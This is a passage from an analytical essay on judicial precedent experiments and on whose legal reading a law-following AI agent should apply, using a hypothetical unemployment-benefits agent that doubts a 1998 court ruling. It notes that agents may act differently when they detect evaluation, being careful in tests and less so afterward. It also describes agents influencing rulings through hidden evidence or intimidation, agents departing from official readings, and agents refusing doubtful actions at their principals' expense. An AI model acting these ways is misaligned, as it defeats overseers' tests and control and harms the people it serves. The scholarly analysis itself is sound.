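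Running a model on the same case hundreds of times is more like interviewing one judge repeatedly than interviewing hundreds of judges. The runs can show very precisely how GPT-4o responds to this appeal, but very little about how it would respond in another case or how another model would respond.

### Larger samples and newer models

In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger version with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Each judge decided an international criminal appeal and chose a prison sentence. The computer randomly assigned each judge a precedent that went against the defendant, favored him, or strongly favored him. It also logged which documents the judge opened.

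*Judges in the Lab* found that precedent had a barely detectable effect. The experiment had about 100 judges for each version of the precedent, so it could probably have detected a difference of about 14 percentage points in a yes-or-no ruling. This makes it much better evidence of a weak effect than the 2016 study. Judges from common-law countries, where precedent is supposed to matter most, did not differ from civil-law judges in their use of documents or their written reasons.

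Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied what the law required, whether it was a precise rule or a looser standard, and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the outcome and none that sympathy did. The sympathy effect found in the 2016 study may therefore be particular to war crimes, or partly a product of that study's small sample.

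In his lecture, Posner described a further experiment on choice of law, the question of which state's or country's law governs a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the governing rules consistently and without a mistake. Posner thinks this rule-following may also be a weakness, since law students are formalists too and few people would want them as judges.

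| Study | Who decided | What law varied | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamann and Klöhn, 2016 | 32 US federal judges | A weak precedent | Not detectable |
| Spamann and Klöhn, 2024 | 91 US law students | The same precedent | Strong |
| *Judges in the Lab* | 299 judges in seven countries | A precedent for or against the defendant | Barely detectable |
| Klerman and Spamann | 61 US federal judges | A rule or standard in an accident case | Weak at best |
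| *Judge AI* | GPT-4o | The same precedent as in 2016 | Strong |

### Precedents from the same court

None of the precedents in these appeals came from a higher court, so a judge who gave them little weight was not disobeying a superior court. *Judges in the Lab* used horizontal precedent, from the participants' own court. The judges in the 2016 experiment decided an appeal at an international tribunal with no court above it, so their precedent must have been horizontal or weaker.

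The experiments therefore don't contradict the field evidence that lower courts follow higher ones, including the study based on random assignment of appeals judges. Judges may well treat a binding decision from a higher court very differently from a weak decision of their own.

GPT-4o's result is hard to interpret for the same reason. The model gave great weight to a precedent that it may have had no duty to follow. That might mean it would follow a higher court's precedent even more readily, or that it leans toward any earlier decision it is shown, whoever made it.

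Some evidence supports the second possibility. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested language models on refund, warranty and claim requests under written policies, showing them similar past requests with the recorded decisions. In close cases, the recorded decisions made all three models more likely to reach the same result. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, this effect was tens of percentage points when the past requests were close variants of the new one. In the two models tested for both effects, the facts of the past requests had the opposite effect. The records had no special authority, and a system that relies on them can repeat a wrongly recorded decision.

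*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that judges and language models both draw on past decisions and are constrained by them. But a duty to obey differs from a tendency to continue a pattern. A dutiful lower court follows one decision by a higher court over ten contrary decisions by courts at its own level, while a system that only continued patterns might follow the ten.

An experiment could test whether a language model responds to a court's rank or only copies the precedent it is given. Researchers would first ask the model to decide a case without any precedent, to learn which reading it prefers. They would then give it a precedent for the opposite reading and say, at random, that it came from a higher, equal, or lower court. If the model switched to that reading 90% of the time for a higher court and 20% for a lower one, it would be responding to rank. A 90% rate for both would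 mean it was only copying.

To follow higher courts, a model must also identify which precedents are still good law. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tests part of this ability by giving models the text of a decision and asking which earlier case it overruled. In practice the task is often harder, because a system about to apply an old case must find any later decision that overruled it.

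### Whose reading a law-following agent should apply

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the person they work for orders it, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The agents they discuss can carry out tasks on a computer as competently as a human expert. An agent can refuse to break the law only if it has some way to decide what the law is.

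O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways an agent could decide legal questions. It could rely on its own judgment of the legal materials, but it might then reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. Or it could act on its prediction of how a court would rule. They find prediction more appealing because it ties the agent's decisions to a human source of authority, but they list several difficulties and leave the choice open.

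Later work has not settled the question. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, again mention predicted court rulings as a possible test of legality. They also ask whether an AI agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose, and point out that agents would apply any such choice automatically and on a large scale. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list the method of interpretation among the decisions an AI system's designers must make.

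An example shows how the five theories differ. Suppose a state uses an AI agent to decide claims for unemployment benefits. The statute pays people who left a job for "good cause". In 1998 the state's highest court held that moving to follow a spouse is not good cause, and the benefits agency has instructed the agent to apply that reading. A woman claims benefits after moving with her husband to another city. The agent works through the statute and its history and concludes that the court was wrong. The theories were developed for judges, so their application to this agent is inferred from their premises unless a source is named.

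### Hierarchy and the agent's office

Under the hierarchy theory, the agent's view of the statute matters only if the agent has authority to act on that view. The agent is not a judge and has no constitutional rank, but a human claims officer in the same job would have to follow the state's highest court. The agency cannot give the agent more authority than that officer would have, so the agent must deny the claim, even if it reads statutes better than every judge in the state.

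The theory is much less useful when the agent works for a private company, because a company is not an inferior court. A trucking company that thinks a precedent is wrong may act on its own reading, get sued and ask the courts to change the law. An agent that helps it do so is not abusing a judicial office, because it doesn't hold one. Developers do rank instructions, and Kolt and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command". That makes the agent subordinate to the developer by design, which is different from having a legal duty to accept a court's reading.

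O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents. They call an entity that has duties but not necessarily rights a "legal actor", an idea that Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, regards as their central innovation. A legislature could use this idea to order agents to follow the precedents of certain courts, but the duty would then come from the statute rather than from any rank the agent already held.

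A more serious difficulty is that the chain of command may not lead to a court. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and that many of the rules binding that branch will probably never come before a judge. On those questions, an agent that simply obeyed its superiors would apply any reading the president's lawyers had approved, including one written to excuse an abuse of power. Human officials can object, leak or resign, and some fear prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI agents in government would lack these restraints if they had no commitment to the law.

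A defender of the hierarchy theory can limit the duty to readings that courts have adopted. This keeps the theory close to its source in Article III, which ranks courts and does not put the president above them. But the agent would then have no official reading to follow on the questions where the executive is least likely to face a judge, and it would have to rely on its own judgment or a prediction.

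### Uniformity when every copy departs

A human judge who rejects a precedent usually acts alone. An AI agent may be one of thousands of copies, and if one concludes that the 1998 decision was wrong, the others probably will too. Under the uniformity argument, what the agent must do therefore depends on how many claims the copies decide.

Suppose the copies all reject the precedent, while human officers decide the remaining claims and follow it. If the copies decide 10% of the claims, two claimants chosen at random will face different law 18% of the time. The figure is 50% if the copies decide half the claims, 18% again if they decide 90%, and zero if they decide them all. The argument therefore gives the agent a strong reason to obey while people and machines share the work, but almost none once a single model does all of it.

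This assumes that the copies agree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that different interpretations of the same rule can make a model's behavior inconsistent, and that training models to follow written principles includes nothing like appellate review to correct this. If small differences in how claimants describe their moves lead the agent to reject the precedent in 70% of cases, two claimants will face different law 42% of the time, even if the same agent decides every claim. The paper proposes rewriting ambiguous rules and instructing models to use fixed methods of interpretation. Either change could make the copies more consistent without making them more obedient to the court.

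That possibility shows why uniformity alone is not enough. If any answer is acceptable as long as everyone gets the same one, the company that supplies the model could change the state's benefits law for everyone by releasing an update, without a legislative vote or a court order. People who had relied on the old rule might not learn of the change until the agent decided their claims.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, calls a related danger "legal monoculture". He expects agents used for different legal tasks to run on a handful of underlying models, so a quirk in one model will spread to all the agents built on it. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that they are right. Ten thousand copies of a model that reject the 1998 decision are about as informative as one, just as courts that copy an earlier court add little evidence that it was right.

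Obedience can also concentrate power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge whose ruling changes the law for every law-following agent in the country. That judge would face intense pressure, and any mistake or odd legal philosophy would take effect everywhere. They suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should decide such disputes first. A panel would protect against one eccentric judge, but every agent would still adopt the panel's mistakes at once.

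### Whose accuracy, and who measures it

Under the error-cost argument, an agent may depart from a court's ruling when it is more often right than the court on that kind of question and the gain in accuracy outweighs the harm of departing. An AI agent could well meet these conditions, because it can read every decision on unemployment benefits in all fifty states before it rules on a claim, which no judge has time to do.

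It is hard to find out whether it does. The choice-of-law experiment is the most direct evidence that models can be more accurate than judges, because the correct answer was clear enough for the researchers to identify mistakes. When an agent and a state supreme court disagree about what "good cause" means, there is no clear answer to check them against.

Researchers sometimes use agreement with judges as the benchmark instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared language models' criminal sentences with the average of judges' sentences, because the correct sentence was unknown. Every model came closer to that average than the judges themselves did, which the researchers take as a sign that models can sentence more accurately.

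This is partly right, because a sentence exactly at the judges' average is never further from the right sentence than the judges are on average. But a sentence merely near their average can be further away. Suppose three judges choose 10, 12 and 14 months, a model chooses 11, and the right sentence is 18. The judges are wrong by six months on average and the model by seven, although the model is only one month from their average. Closeness to judges also cannot show that a model is right in a case where it disagrees with them.

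An agency can test an agent's accuracy on 5,000 practice cases before using it, which nobody can do with a new judge, and the result will apply to every copy of the agent. The agency could then permit departures only on questions where the agent had a good enough record, and withdraw the permission if the record got worse. This weakens the usual argument for a rule without exceptions, which is that overconfident judges would decide for themselves when an exception applied.

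The record is useful only if the agent behaves at work as it did in the tests. Kolt points out that AI agents can often tell when someone is evaluating them and may act differently. An agent that wanted more freedom would have a reason to be careful during the tests and less careful afterward. The agency would also need someone to grade the answers to disputed questions. If the graders defer to the state's highest court, the agent can never score well by disagreeing with it. If they use their own judgment, the agency has in effect replaced the court with its graders.

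### Predicting the authority, or asking it

Under the prediction theory, the agent should grant the woman's claim if it expects the state's highest court would now decide the question differently. The result is the same under the proxy model, unless that court has told lower courts not to anticipate its decisions. Forecasters are much better at predicting which side will win a case than at predicting overrulings, so a careful agent would rarely have enough evidence to depart from precedent.

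O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent acts in the world and so might be able to influence the ruling it is predicting, a problem that hardly arises with judges. It could expect to win because it plans to hide evidence, intimidate a juror or persuade the president to issue a pardon, but none of this makes the conduct legal. They compare the agent to a federal court predicting a state court's view of state law, which may not base its forecast on the fact that the deciding state justice is easy to bribe.

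The same restriction has to cover cases that will never reach a court. Suppose a company's agent is deciding whether to dump a chemical in a river. If someone sues, a court has a 90% chance of finding the dumping illegal, but the chance that anyone will find out and sue is only 2%. The chance of losing in court is therefore 1.8%, so an agent that looked at the law as Holmes's "bad man" does would dump the chemical. A law-following agent has to base its decision on the 90% figure, because that is the chance that a court would find the dumping illegal if it heard the case with all the evidence.

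Predicting courts will also become harder to separate from predicting models. Posner cites surveys in which most federal judges report using AI tools in some way. If judges consult the same model that the agent runs on, the agent will partly be predicting its own answer when it predicts their rulings. Its predictions might then be right more often without being any better grounded in law.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even perfectly accurate AI forecasts would not supply the kind of reasons a valid judicial decision needs. An AI system, on his account, predicts a good judge's decision from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. The woman who loses her claim is entitled to know why the statute does not cover her, and a prediction that the court would probably reject the claim does not give her that reason.

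Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what actually produced its decision. It is less clear that this distinguishes machines from people, because the judges in the 2016 experiment wrote about precedent, which had no detectable effect on their votes, and left out the defendant's character, which did. Their stated reasons were at least public, so a higher court could have checked them. The same would be true of reasons that an agent was required to write.

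An AI agent can ask its superiors for clarification, which lower federal courts can almost never do. A district judge who suspects that the justices have changed their minds cannot ask them, so she has to predict how they would rule or follow their existing precedent. The benefits agent can send its question to the agency's lawyers before it decides, and if 300 claimants have moved to follow a spouse, one answer will settle all 300 claims. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law, the law on acting for someone else, sometimes obliges an agent to seek clarification from the person it represents.

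This removes most of the justification for acting on a prediction when the authority is an agency or an employer. A deputy who can ask his superior what she wants has little excuse for guessing. Being able to ask helps less when the authority is a court, because a court will usually answer only when somebody brings it a case. An agency can bring about such a case by denying a claim, explaining its doubts and supporting the claimant's appeal.

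### Disagreeing without departing

An agent doesn't have to choose between two readings of a law when one course of action is lawful under both. Suppose an official reading allows a company to sell its customers' medical data, but the agent thinks the statute forbids it. Declining the sale is lawful under both readings. The same is true if the official reading forbids the sale and the agent thinks it is legal. Agents can often avoid choosing between readings by refusing doubtful actions, but the people they work for lose business as a result.

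The benefits claim is different because somebody loses either way. Paying the woman breaks the law as the court reads it, and refusing her, or doing nothing, breaks the law as the agent reads it. The agent can follow the precedent, explain why it disagrees and refer the question upward, as Florida requires of its intermediate courts.

That would answer Kolt and colleagues' concern that AI systems which never contest entrenched interpretations of the law would create their own problems. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. If agents replaced human claims officers and applied every precedent without objecting, higher courts would hear fewer complaints about bad ones.

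The volume of objections should be manageable. If the agent decides 200,000 claims a year and disagrees with the official reading in 1% of them, it will have 2,000 objections. Most will concern the same few questions, so it can write one memorandum per question. The agency could ignore the memoranda, so it might have to publish them or send them to the legislature.

Like State Oil in *Khan*, the woman whose claim the agent denies gains little from a subordinate's obedience, because the benefits go to other people. Kolt and colleagues think a robustly aligned system must refuse to carry out laws that support slavery or genocide, but they also warn that agents which choose the laws they follow could erode the rule of law. A mistaken reading of an unemployment statute is far from that extreme. Harder cases lie in between, such as a valid tax law that falls mainly on a minority with too little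 political power to change it. Kolt and colleagues leave such cases open. The five theories do not settle them either, because they give reasons to accept a superior's legal mistakes but no test for how unjust a mistake must be before obedience is wrong.
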